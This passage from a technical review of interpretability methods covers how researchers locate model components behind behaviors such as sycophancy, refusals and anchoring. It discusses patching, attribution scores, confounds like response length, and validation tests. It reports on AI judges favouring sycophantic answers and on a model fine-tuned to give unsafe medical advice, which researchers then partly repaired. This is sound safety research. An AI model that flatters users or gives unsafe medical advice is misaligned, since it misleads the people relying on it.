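| Nothing | 4 |
| A's activation | 6 |
| B's output | 6 |
| A's weights | 6 |
| B's weights | 4 |

To score a component c, they divide the change it produces by the full difference between the two models:

effect of c = (F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

In the toy model, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Sun and colleagues studied instructions such as "write in capital letters" and computed a steering vector for each one from the tuned model's activations. Their F is an internal measure, the similarity between this vector and the model's activation at one chosen layer and position, though F could also be a preference margin.

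Sun and colleagues ran their main experiments on base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads greatly reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had a stronger effect in both tests. The researchers infer that the neurons' new weights produce the signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

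They also traced backward from the top 20 heads to find the neurons whose changed weights contributed most to them. On average, weight patching had directly found 34–37% of these neurons, rising to 54–57% for the best-matching head on each task. This supports the proposed order, though some overlap is expected because both methods tend to rank neurons higher when their weights changed a lot.

Some of the difference between heads and neurons may come from the method. The researchers copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same keys and values. If training altered a head mainly through its keys or values, weight patching would miss the change.

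Copying one component at a time can also miss changes that work only together. Suppose training makes one neuron detect a flaw and another respond to the first. Copying only the second into the base model does nothing, because the first neuron there doesn't produce the new signal. Sun and colleagues saw signs of such interactions. Disabling a small set of early neurons could make performance collapse, even though no single neuron was responsible. The rankings of weight changes that Arora and colleagues trained can account for such combinations.

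Exact weight patching of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B took about 5.6 days. A first-order estimate, analogous to attribution patching, took five seconds:

estimated change in F = Σ (tuned weight − base weight) × ∂F/∂weight

The sum covers the component's weights, and the gradient comes from the base model. About two thirds of the estimated top 20 heads matched the exact top 20. The estimated and exact top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model but by only 53% and 49% in the larger ones.

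No one has yet tested weight patching directly on preference pairs. Sun and colleagues chose six instructions for which their internal vector worked well and left out others for which it was too weak. They also didn't know in advance which weights were responsible, as they would have if they had planted the mechanism themselves. To apply it to DPO, a researcher could set F to the margin, use the models from before and after training, and check whether the components with the largest effects also change the text the model writes.

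### Repairing a model with 17 attention heads

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 shows that activation patching between models can be useful even when it doesn't identify the weights that changed. The researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to give bad medical advice through fine-tuning, not preference training, and tried to repair it by copying activations from the model before that fine-tuning.

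The search started with 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons and kept the 200 whose weights had changed most during fine-tuning. It then patched each of these separately and measured how far the model moved toward the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. It added the best candidates to a set one at a time, rejecting any that lowered the model's score on science questions too much. The final set contained 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19.

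An AI judge then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced them.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad-advice training | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| After it | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| With one activation direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
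| With a system message asking for safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The patch almost restored the original model's behavior and did much better than removing the average difference between the two models' activations. But the components that affected behavior most were not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most (rank correlation −0.167).

The heads probably pass on a change made elsewhere. Each patched head brings in information that the original model computed in all its earlier layers, so patching 17 heads can undo the effects of changes in many other places. The researcher describes the fine-tuning as changing only the MLPs' output weights, which would leave the heads' own weights unchanged. However, every head would then have scored zero in the first step of the search, leaving no basis for choosing among them, so it is unclear whether some of the 17 heads had changed too.

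The researcher advises treating each number as a worked example, because the study used one random seed, two models and AI judges instead of doctors. In the second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 before the bad-advice training, but only after the researcher loosened the limit on changes to the science score. Both models learned the bad advice through a small set of added weights, with the original weights frozen. The researcher doubts the method would work as well after full fine-tuning, which could make activations harder to exchange between models.

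The multiple-choice scores also predicted the written answers poorly. The 17 heads moved the model toward the safe medical answer by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components, but they also raised the score on the unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits. The system message scored slightly higher on multiple choice than the three example answers (12.7 against 11.7), but it led to less than half as many safe written answers.

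## When a score reflects the objective instead of the behavior

In the medical experiment, multiple-choice scores poorly predicted the advice the model wrote. Preference margins have a similar weakness because they reflect everything that makes one response more likely than the other, and the behavior of interest may be only a small part of that. A component can therefore affect the margin without being involved in the behavior.

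Exact patching removes the Taylor error in attribution patching, but it doesn't fix this problem because it still measures the component's effect on the wrong quantity.

### A head that delays the end of the text

Suppose a researcher collects haiku pairs in which the critical reply always has ten sentences and the flattering one has six. Each reply finishes with an end-of-text token. Whenever a sentence ends, the model gives this token a probability of 0.2.

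One attention head, the "delay head", has no influence on tone. Patching it lowers the logit of the end-of-text token by 1 at every position. Wherever a reply continues after a sentence, the word that actually comes next becomes more likely, and its log-probability rises by

−log(1 − 0.2 + 0.2e⁻¹) ≈ 0.135

The log-probability of the end-of-text token falls by about 0.865 where each reply ends. Each reply ends once, so the two decreases cancel in the margin. Each time a reply continues after a sentence, its log-probability rises by 0.135. The critical reply continues after nine sentences and the flattering one after five, so the margin rises by 4 × 0.135 = 0.54.

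A second head, the "criticism head", makes criticism more likely and raises the margin by 0.30 on every pair. The delay head still ranks first, and exact patching confirms its score.

The researcher then adds pairs in which the critical reply has six sentences and the flattering one has ten. On these, the delay head lowers the margin by 0.54, while the criticism head raises it by 0.30 as before. The average scores depend on the mix:

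| Share of pairs with a longer critical reply | Delay head | Criticism head |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 |

The delay head ranks first only when the critical reply is longer in more than about 78% of pairs. Rebalancing the pairs works because effects with opposite signs cancel, so the researcher must average signed effects. Rebalancing doesn't change the delay head's average absolute effect, which stays at 0.54.

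Dividing each reply's log-probability by its number of tokens does not solve the problem. With 20 tokens per sentence, the delay head adds 0.351 to the total log-probability of the 200-token critical reply and subtracts 0.189 from that of the 120-token flattering reply, which raises the normalized margin by 0.0033. If the criticism head adds 0.15 to the critical reply's total and subtracts 0.15 from the flattering reply's, it raises the margin by only 0.0020. Normalization removes an effect that is equal at every token, but the delay head raises the log-probability of some tokens and lowers that of the last one.

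### Length and style in real preference data

The length bias varies between datasets. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred responses averaged 956 characters and dispreferred ones 940, a difference too small to matter much. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred responses to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with ratings of safety-critical qualities. A component that favors the preferred response in such pairs could therefore favor length over safety.

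Formatting can be a stronger confound. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. A head that starts bulleted lists could therefore score well on pairs collected to study helpfulness.

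Labels from models can make this problem worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature and showed them to people and AI judges. The judges preferred the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A researcher who uses such a judge to label pairs for honesty may get many labels backwards.

Sycophantic replies can also be shorter than critical ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) analyzed 14,375 replies from eight models to people describing conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and prompt. So even when both replies in a pair are sampled from the model itself, the critical one may be longer, as in the delay head example.

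Tone can also affect a score. The "provocative" latent may have ranked first in both of OpenAI's cases partly because the undesirable responses were more dramatic than the desirable ones.

### Changing one feature at a time

A researcher can write balanced pairs instead of searching for them. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a response to add one feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that traces of the rewriting would appear in both. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used math answers, which can be correct whether short or long, to measure a preference for length with correctness held fixed.

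For the haiku, the researcher could pair a short critical reply with a longer one that makes the same criticisms. The criticism head should have almost no effect on this pair's margin, while the delay head should score about as highly as before. However, rewritten responses may be less typical of what the model writes.

Plotting a component's effect against the difference in length between the two responses can also reveal the problem. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) plotted the preference margin this way, with separate plots for pairs where the preferred response was longer and pairs where it was shorter. If a component's effect grows with the length difference and changes sign when the shorter response is preferred, the effect probably comes from length.

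But correcting for one feature can introduce another. Lamparth and colleagues penalized long replies while training a small Llama model with a reward model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy.

Selecting pairs can create a similar substitution, even though ranking components doesn't push a model's text in any direction. Critical replies that are shorter than the flattering ones may also be blunter or more confident, so a head for confident wording could take the delay head's place. Matryoshka Attribution is closer to Lamparth and colleagues' experiment because it trains its ranking to improve the chosen score.

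Balance on average may also hide imbalances within groups. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction that cut the average strength of the correlation between rating and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Similarly, critical replies might be longer for poems and shorter for essays. The average length difference could then be zero, but a head active only on poems would still score higher because of the length difference there.

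Rebalancing can also correct too much, because length is sometimes part of the behavior. Explaining a flaw takes more words than saying that a poem is lovely, so a head that keeps the model writing after its opening compliment might be one reason it reaches the criticism. Rebalancing would remove this head from the top of the list, so it makes sense to keep the rankings from before and after rebalancing and test the heads whose ranks differ.

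### A few tokens can dominate the sum

The margin is a sum of hundreds of terms, but a few of them can account for most of a component's score. Suppose one head adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each of 100 words in the critical reply, for a total of 2. Another head copies unusual words from the user's poem. It adds 3 to the log-probability of one word, "lilacs", which appears only in the critical reply, so it ranks higher than the first head. Adding more pairs won't necessarily fix this, because critical replies may quote the poem more often than flattering ones do.

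Recording each token's contribution exposes the problem. The researcher can then leave out the three tokens that contribute most to each component's score and rank the components again. The copying head's score falls from 3 to 0, while the other head's falls only from 2 to 1.94. Sometimes the token that contributes most is the important one, such as "No" at the start of a refusal, so the researcher should check the tokens before discarding them.

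Annotators may also base their choice on a small part of the response. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes preference data collected by the French government, warns of "prefix bias", the disproportionate influence of a response's opening on people's judgments. If annotators chose a response for its first sentence, most of the margin comes from text that barely affected their choice. Computing the margin on the first sentence alone gives a ranking closer to what they judged.

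### Components that affect every response

Once the replies diverge, the effects of general language components no longer cancel exactly. Suppose neuron A adds 5.0 to the log-probability of the critical reply and 4.6 to that of the flattering one, while neuron B adds 0.2 to the first and subtracts 0.2 from the second. Both neurons raise the margin between the replies by 0.4. Adding each neuron's two effects instead of subtracting them gives 9.6 for A and 0 for B, which shows that A mainly makes both replies more likely.

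In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) provide evidence of how similarly a model processes the two responses. They trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF pairs about helpfulness, harmlessness or both, then compared each neuron's activation on preferred and dispreferred responses. The root-mean-square difference was between 0.001 and 0.005 in their model-by-model results. In the text, they report an average of 0.0082 for the harmlessness models, which is higher than any of the individual figures.

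Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mostly the same neurons process both responses. This suggests that selecting the neurons most active on preferred responses will mainly find neurons active on any response. Those neurons could still be relevant to the preference, because tiny shifts in many neurons can add up, as they did in the toxicity experiments. The differences are also hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations usually are.

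The researchers selected the top 10% of neurons in this way for each objective. The helpfulness and harmlessness selections overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random selections with the same share of neurons in each layer. When they set the shared neurons to zero in the models trained on both objectives, accuracy fell by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

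Both objectives had therefore selected the most influential neurons. Part of the gap could come from the method. With the overlap measure used, a 50% overlap makes the shared group twice as large as either of the others. Setting a very active neuron to zero also disturbs the network a lot, whatever the neuron does.

The shared neurons were not simply general-purpose, though. Tanwar and Atanasova copied these neurons' activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, the two copies tended to change accuracy in opposite directions. Their agreement score was −0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the score was close to zero. A neuron can appear on both lists and still carry different information for each objective.

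Testing unrelated abilities is a more direct way to detect general components. Arora and colleagues ranked the instruction-tuning weight changes behind refusals in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the same loss for a gradient-based ranking and a learned one, Matryoshka Attribution. Undoing the top 2% of changes in either ranking removed most refusals. But accuracy on school math problems fell from 29.5% to 10.5% with the gradient-based ranking, and only to 28.5% with the learned one. The gradient-based selection therefore included weights the model needed for math, which measuring refusals alone would not have shown.

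A component can also get a high score by correcting another component. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still receive importance from gradients, integrated gradients and several other methods. Suppose head A's activation is the user's enthusiasm plus the formality of the prompt, and head B's is the formality alone. If the margin is B − A, formality cancels and the margin depends only on enthusiasm. With a formality of 2 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives B a score of 2, although B's activation contains no information about the user's opinion. If the baseline is a matching "hate" prompt with the same formality, B's activation does not change and its score is 0.

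### Text the model would not write

When a person wrote one of the responses, heads, like SAE latents, can score highly just for distinguishing the two writers. A single unusual opening phrase may be enough to produce a high score, because it also changes the model's predictions for every later word.

One control is to compare each response's average log-probability per token with that of text sampled from the model. If a response is far less likely than the samples, the researcher can rank the components again using on-policy pairs and see which ones remain near the top.

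More generally, Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every response. Their proof constructs cases that look identical on the fixed responses but have different outcomes because the starting language models differ.

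They also proved that evaluating models trained with the original and corrected rewards is enough to distinguish the outcomes, as long as the evaluation measures true quality and the other features. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all of this evidence. The proof does not cover component rankings, but these have a similar gap, because a patch's effect on the margin between two fixed replies does not show how the patch changes all the other replies the model could write.

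### Checking the score before locating anything

A researcher can test whether a score tracks the behavior before ranking any components. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) did this for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to shift an estimate toward it.

The experiment used 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical answers to choose from. A sentence about a slot machine came before each question and contained a low or high number, called the anchor. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A control prompt replaced the anchor with a string of X's with the same number of tokens. The order of the answers also varied, because models can favor particular letters or positions.

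Their score was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer matching the anchor. To measure the behavior, they averaged the nine answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, and calculated how far the anchor moved this average as a share of the answers' range. They then correlated the fall in the score with this shift across questions. The table shows the results for high anchors. The last column gives the CPR of circuits found with EAP-IG. This version of CPR cannot exceed 1.

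| Model | Change in score | Shift in average answer | Correlation | Circuit CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.29 | +0.134 | 0.73 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −7.10 | +0.202 | 0.60 | 0.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.31 | +0.042 | 0.75 | 0.971 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −1.41 | +0.023 | 0.18 | 0.953 |

The score correlated strongly with the behavior in the two base models (0.73 and 0.75) but weakly in the instruction-tuned Llama model (0.18). The instruction-tuned model's score changed 4.5 times as much as the base model's, but its average answer moved only about half as far. For low anchors, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.47.

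The circuits nevertheless recovered the score almost equally well in all four models. Faithfulness can therefore be high even when the score is a poor measure of the behavior. Owusu and colleagues used the score in every model because its average change always had the expected sign, and they describe the results as circuits for this one measure of anchoring. The circuit for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama model deserves the least confidence as an explanation of why the answers move.

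The test format also mattered. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors lowered the average answer and high anchors raised it on 66% of questions when there were nine options, but on only 2% when there were two. A preference pair also has two options, but the model doesn't see them side by side, so the same problem may not arise. Still, the result shows that a convenient format can make the behavior almost disappear.

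For the haiku, a researcher could sample 20 replies to each "love" prompt and each "hate" prompt and count how many are critical. If the margin is a good score, the poems where changing "love" to "hate" raises the margin most should also be the ones where the change makes criticism much more common. Successful steering can't replace this check, because steering random heads also eliminated sycophancy in the haiku experiments.

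### A theorem about attribution scores

Even with balanced pairs and a well-chosen margin, an attribution score may not answer the researcher's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

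The theorem concerns how the output changes when a feature moves a limited amount from its actual value, such as whether raising the feature increases or decreases the output. The proof makes two main assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range being studied. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior within that range with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

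Suppose a test uses only the attribution scores to decide whether the output rises or falls. Its specificity is the chance of a correct answer on the rising model where it does worst, and its sensitivity is the same for falling models. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No test based on the scores can guarantee a better combination than such guesses.

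An example with one activation shows why. Let the activation a have a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. In the first model, the margin is 2a, so it rises from 0 to 2. In the second, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 2.2 at a = 0.9, then falls, passing through 2 at a = 1. Integrated gradients gives a score of 2 in both cases, because the score depends only on the total change in the margin between the baseline and the actual value. But raising the activation slightly above 1 increases the margin in the first model and decreases it in the second.

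The theorem rules out a guarantee for every model in a rich class, but the scores could still be informative about the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all their experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments did not cover language models or internal components.

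The theorem does not apply to plain gradients for sufficiently small changes, since a gradient is the local rate of change. It also does not cover the effect that activation patching measures, which comes from moving an activation all the way to its contrasting value. In the example with one activation, the score of 2 equals that effect exactly. With several components it may not, as the two interchangeable heads showed. The theorem is most relevant to steering, because a positive integrated-gradients score does not guarantee that amplifying a latent will promote the behavior.

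Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution. The first is that the method learns an order, which stays the same if a constant is added to every score. That isn't enough by itself, because sorting integrated-gradients scores also produces such an order, and sorting cannot add information that the scores lack. The second, more convincing reason is that Matryoshka Attribution trains its ranking on a loss that the researcher chooses. This follows the recommendation of Bilodeau and colleagues to define the task precisely and then seek "a method that directly optimizes the task".

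A method that the theorem doesn't cover may still fail. Direct optimization also makes the choice of loss more important. If the critical reply is longer in every pair and the loss is based on the margin, the method is likely to rank the delay head near the top.

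## How to test whether a located component causes the behavior

An attribution score estimates what would happen if a component changed, so a high score is a prediction researchers can test. The table lists the main tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the top-ranked components exactly | They really do affect the score | The score may reflect length, style or another confound in the pairs |
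| Remove the components, then keep only them | How far the score depends on them, and how much of it they can produce | Other sets of components may do equally well |
| Repeat with matched random components | The chosen components matter more than similar ones | They may matter for everything the model does |
| Use new pairs and paraphrases | The effect isn't limited to the original examples | The new pairs may share the old confound |
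| Sample new responses and grade them for the behavior | Changing the components changes what the model does | The change may come from general damage |
| Measure unrelated abilities | The effect is fairly specific | Some abilities that nobody measured may have changed |

The delay head from the haiku example, which lengthens a reply without affecting its tone, would pass the patching and removal tests and easily outperform random heads. It would also do well on new pairs if the critical replies in those pairs are also longer. But patching it would make newly sampled replies longer without making them more critical.

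A comparison with random components is fair only if the random components resemble the chosen ones. If the researcher chose five heads in layers 12 to 16, each random set should contain five heads from those layers, ideally with activations that change about as much between the two prompts as those of the chosen heads. The comparison also needs more than one random set. With 100 sets, the researcher can count how many affect the behavior at least as much as the chosen heads do.

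### Removing components and keeping only them

To test whether some heads are necessary for criticism of the haiku, a researcher runs the "hate" prompt and replaces those heads' outputs with their outputs from the "love" prompt. If the margin falls, the criticism depended on those heads.

To test whether the heads are sufficient, the researcher puts their "hate" outputs into the "love" run. The researcher can then either let the rest of the model recompute or hold every other component at its "love" value, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does. Holding them fixed is stricter because the chosen heads must raise the margin without later layers adding to their effect.

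The two tests can give opposite answers. Take two heads with activations a and b, both 1 on the "hate" prompt and 0 on the "love" prompt:

| Margin | Fall when a is removed | Rise when only a is present |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − ab (either head is enough) | 0 | 1 |
| ab (both heads are needed) | 1 | 0 |
| (a + b) / 2 (each head adds half) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Testing both heads as a group finds them in all three cases.

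A sufficiency test can also overstate how well a circuit performs. When Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated circuits made of individual connections, keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the connections their search had selected. The extra connections produced much of the accuracy in those cases, so the higher accuracy was not evidence for the circuit itself.

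### Backup components

Removing a component can change what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads. It occurred in several model families and sizes, on ordinary training text as well as narrow tasks.

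Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin in a normal run. When a researcher removes it, later heads add 1.4 more, so the margin falls by only 0.6. A researcher who keeps only heads whose removal lowers the margin by more than 1.0 would miss this one.

Some of this repair happens without backup heads. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the final residual vector to a standard size. If removing a head makes the vector shorter, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less once the head is removed.

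The amount of repair varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. When it does, removing a head that favors criticism would raise the margin, so the head would appear to favor flattery.

To check for compensation, a researcher can remove the head again while holding all later components at their original activations. In the example, the margin then falls by the full 2.0. This test measures only the head's direct effect, so it can't replace the ordinary removal test. But a direct effect much larger than the total effect suggests that later components are compensating.

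*The Hydra Effect* describes how another component can take over when the original is disabled. Which of the two counts as responsible for the behavior depends on the purpose. The original component explains the model's normal reply, but a developer who wants to eliminate the behavior has to deal with the backup too.

### Why successful steering or editing does not prove localization

Researchers often support a claim about where a behavior is located by changing the model there and showing that the behavior changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that edits work better where the localization signal is stronger, that changing the behavior requires editing that location, or that no other location would work better.

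In one experiment with GPT-J, causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing methods could rewrite facts by changing layers 4–9. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). This can happen because every layer writes to the same residual stream, so an edit only has to add a signal strong enough to change the output, wherever the original fact came from.

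Hase and colleagues found that average editing success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, which makes the result look more dramatic. But they found the same pattern with other editing methods, success measures and models. Tracing predicted success better when the edit imitated the tracing procedure, by restoring the correct answer after they had added noise to the subject. Even then, the choice of layer mattered much more than the tracing results.

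Earlier research had linked certain attention heads to truthfulness, partly because a simple steering method worked well on them but much less well on random heads. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) used IPO, a preference objective related to DPO, to find the best possible intervention at those heads. This intervention was about as effective as training the model with IPO without restricting it to those heads. But interventions optimized at 16 random heads often worked just as well.

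The random heads may have had no role in truthfulness, because an optimized intervention can add a signal that a head never carried. The study also shows that the result of a comparison with random heads depends on the quality of the intervention. With a crude method, the chosen heads may outperform random heads only because they are easier to steer.

Other replies to Hase and colleagues are more favorable to localization. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded, and the correlation was 0.33. These correlations are across layers, whereas the −0.13 for GPT-J is across facts at a single layer, so the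 results don't contradict each other.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the usual localization methods select the wrong stage of the computation. Causal tracing and attribution patching favored components that extract a fact for output over components that look it up. The paper argues that editing the extraction components is less robust. If the lookup still works, the model may be able to express the old fact by another route. On this view, localization can guide editing, but a large effect on the output is a poor criterion for choosing which components to edit.

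Anyone who uses steering as evidence of where a behavior is located should put the same effort into steering other components. In the haiku experiments, steering random heads, or even all the heads at once, could work about as well as steering the selected ones. Such a result shows that the researcher can control the behavior, but it doesn't show where the behavior comes from.

### Tests with a known answer

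In most language models, nobody knows which components cause a given behavior. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) created cases where those components were known. A small transformer with 16 attention heads learned to classify sequences by reading label tokens at certain positions. Asiaee then moved the labels and fine-tuned only three heads to read them at the new positions. Methods for finding these planted heads either compared the two models or patched activations from the fine-tuned model into the original.

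In a harder version, Asiaee copied the planted heads into three other heads, the distractors, but scaled the distractors' output weights down to 5%. The distractors' activations differed a lot between the two models but had little effect on the answer.

The table shows the Jaccard overlap between the selected and planted heads, averaged over five runs. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, so if each set has three heads and two match, it is 2/4, or 0.5.

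| How the heads were selected | No distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy patching | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times change in activation | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Size of the change in activation | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| At random | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Greedy patching adds heads one at a time, choosing the head that most improves the result given those already patched. With distractors, the averages and standard errors imply that it found 13 of the 15 planted heads across the five runs. The gradient method found 12, patching each head separately found 11, and activation size found 9. The counts for the two patching methods and the gradient method are so close that their ranking is uncertain.

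The drop for activation size is much clearer. Without distractors, this method identified every planted head, but only because no other heads had large changes in activation. Asiaee designed the distractors to mislead it, so the experiment shows that the method can fail badly but doesn't measure how often.

Trying every possible set of three heads did no better than the greedy search, so the remaining errors came from the patching score. One possible reason is that Asiaee patched each head before its output weights, which fine-tuning had also changed. Without distractors, the best set of three recovered only 71% of the fine-tuned model's improvement.

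Asiaee also compared ordinary and fine-tuned versions of Pythia-410M, and one result shows that a ranking of components can pass several tests while measuring the wrong thing. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, patching the top five of 408 components recovered 93% of the improvement in the log-probability of the correct answer. The ranking also stayed similar when Asiaee reworded the prompt (Spearman correlation of 0.82).

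But 89% of the improvement came from the end-of-text token after the answer. Fine-tuning had taught the model to stop after one letter. Its accuracy was 24%, about the 25% expected from guessing. The top five components therefore mostly explain stopping and formatting, and Asiaee describes the result as a change in the likelihood of the answer text. Sampling new answers and grading them, as the stronger tests require, would have revealed this even without splitting the score by token.

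The patching results did not show where to train the model either. For school math problems, Asiaee trained small sets of added weights in the layers that contained the highest-ranked heads. The average loss was 1.31, compared with 1.28 when the same number of weights was placed in random layers and 1.23 when it was spread over all layers. Asiaee chose the layers without considering the MLPs, which were often among the highest-ranked components, so a better choice might have helped.

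### Whether paraphrases yield the same circuit

A component may score highly because of the particular wording of the prompts. *Beyond Patching* cites earlier findings that circuits discovered with one fixed template do not always carry over to paraphrases. Its method averages the weight gradients over several paraphrases of each example. It then looks for directions that many examples share within each layer's attention or MLP weights, and gives high scores to the parts that contribute most to those directions.

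Suppose one weight has gradients of 3.0 and 3.2 on two wordings of a prompt, while a second has gradients of 4.0 and −3.8. The second weight looks more important on the first wording, but its average gradient is only 0.1, compared with 3.1 for the first weight. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method ranked components about as well as or better than EAP-type methods did, and it didn't need contrasting prompts. On the name task in GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked heads were all in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

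Averaging over paraphrases reduces the influence of any one wording, but it does not show that two sets of paraphrases would yield the same circuit. A researcher can check this by splitting the paraphrases in half, ranking the components on each half, and comparing the rankings.

The mechanism may be the same even if the two lists differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested copying with prompts such as "A B C D … A B C", where the model should continue with D, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. Their 75 circuits looked specialized for rare or common tokens, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest of the five models, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

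To check that the tests behind these findings could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They disabled components and confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. The tests detected the difference in all six.

For the haiku, a researcher might find one set of heads using "I love this haiku" and another using "This poem means a lot to me". Before concluding that the model handles the two wordings differently, the researcher should test each set on the other wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

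### One behavior through several tests

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) combined several methods to study how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 36-layer model, chooses between short-term and long-term options. In one prompt, the head of a household chooses between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years.

The researchers first applied the gradient method EAP-IG to shorter prompts with two options, such as "firefighting and troubleshooting" or "culture-building and capability development". The scores were very diffuse. No component had as much as 1% of the total, and the list had no natural cutoff. The researchers therefore used the scores as a "selection prior" to narrow the search and did not claim to have found a circuit. The pattern across layers was clearer, with high scores concentrated in layers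 21–35 and attention scores peaking at layer 24.

They then patched whole attention and MLP outputs on 71 pairs of investment prompts. Attention at layer 24 had the largest effect. Replacing its output with the one from the contrasting prompt disrupted the choice by 0.56, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the two prompts. Restoring this output alone recovered only about 0.17, as inferred from the gap they report between disruption and recovery.

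Layer 24 has high necessity but low sufficiency, probably because it depends on other parts that also have to carry the right information, as in the case of two heads that are both needed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy, but if other components could replace layer 24, removing it should do little damage.

The prompt pairs also limit what the patching can show about preferences. In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts included an explicit deadline, such as a requirement to choose what is best over 8 months, so the experiment mostly measured how the model uses a deadline in the prompt. In the 10 pairs with no deadline, only attention at layers 21–22 had much effect, and the late MLPs that had ranked highly had little effect.

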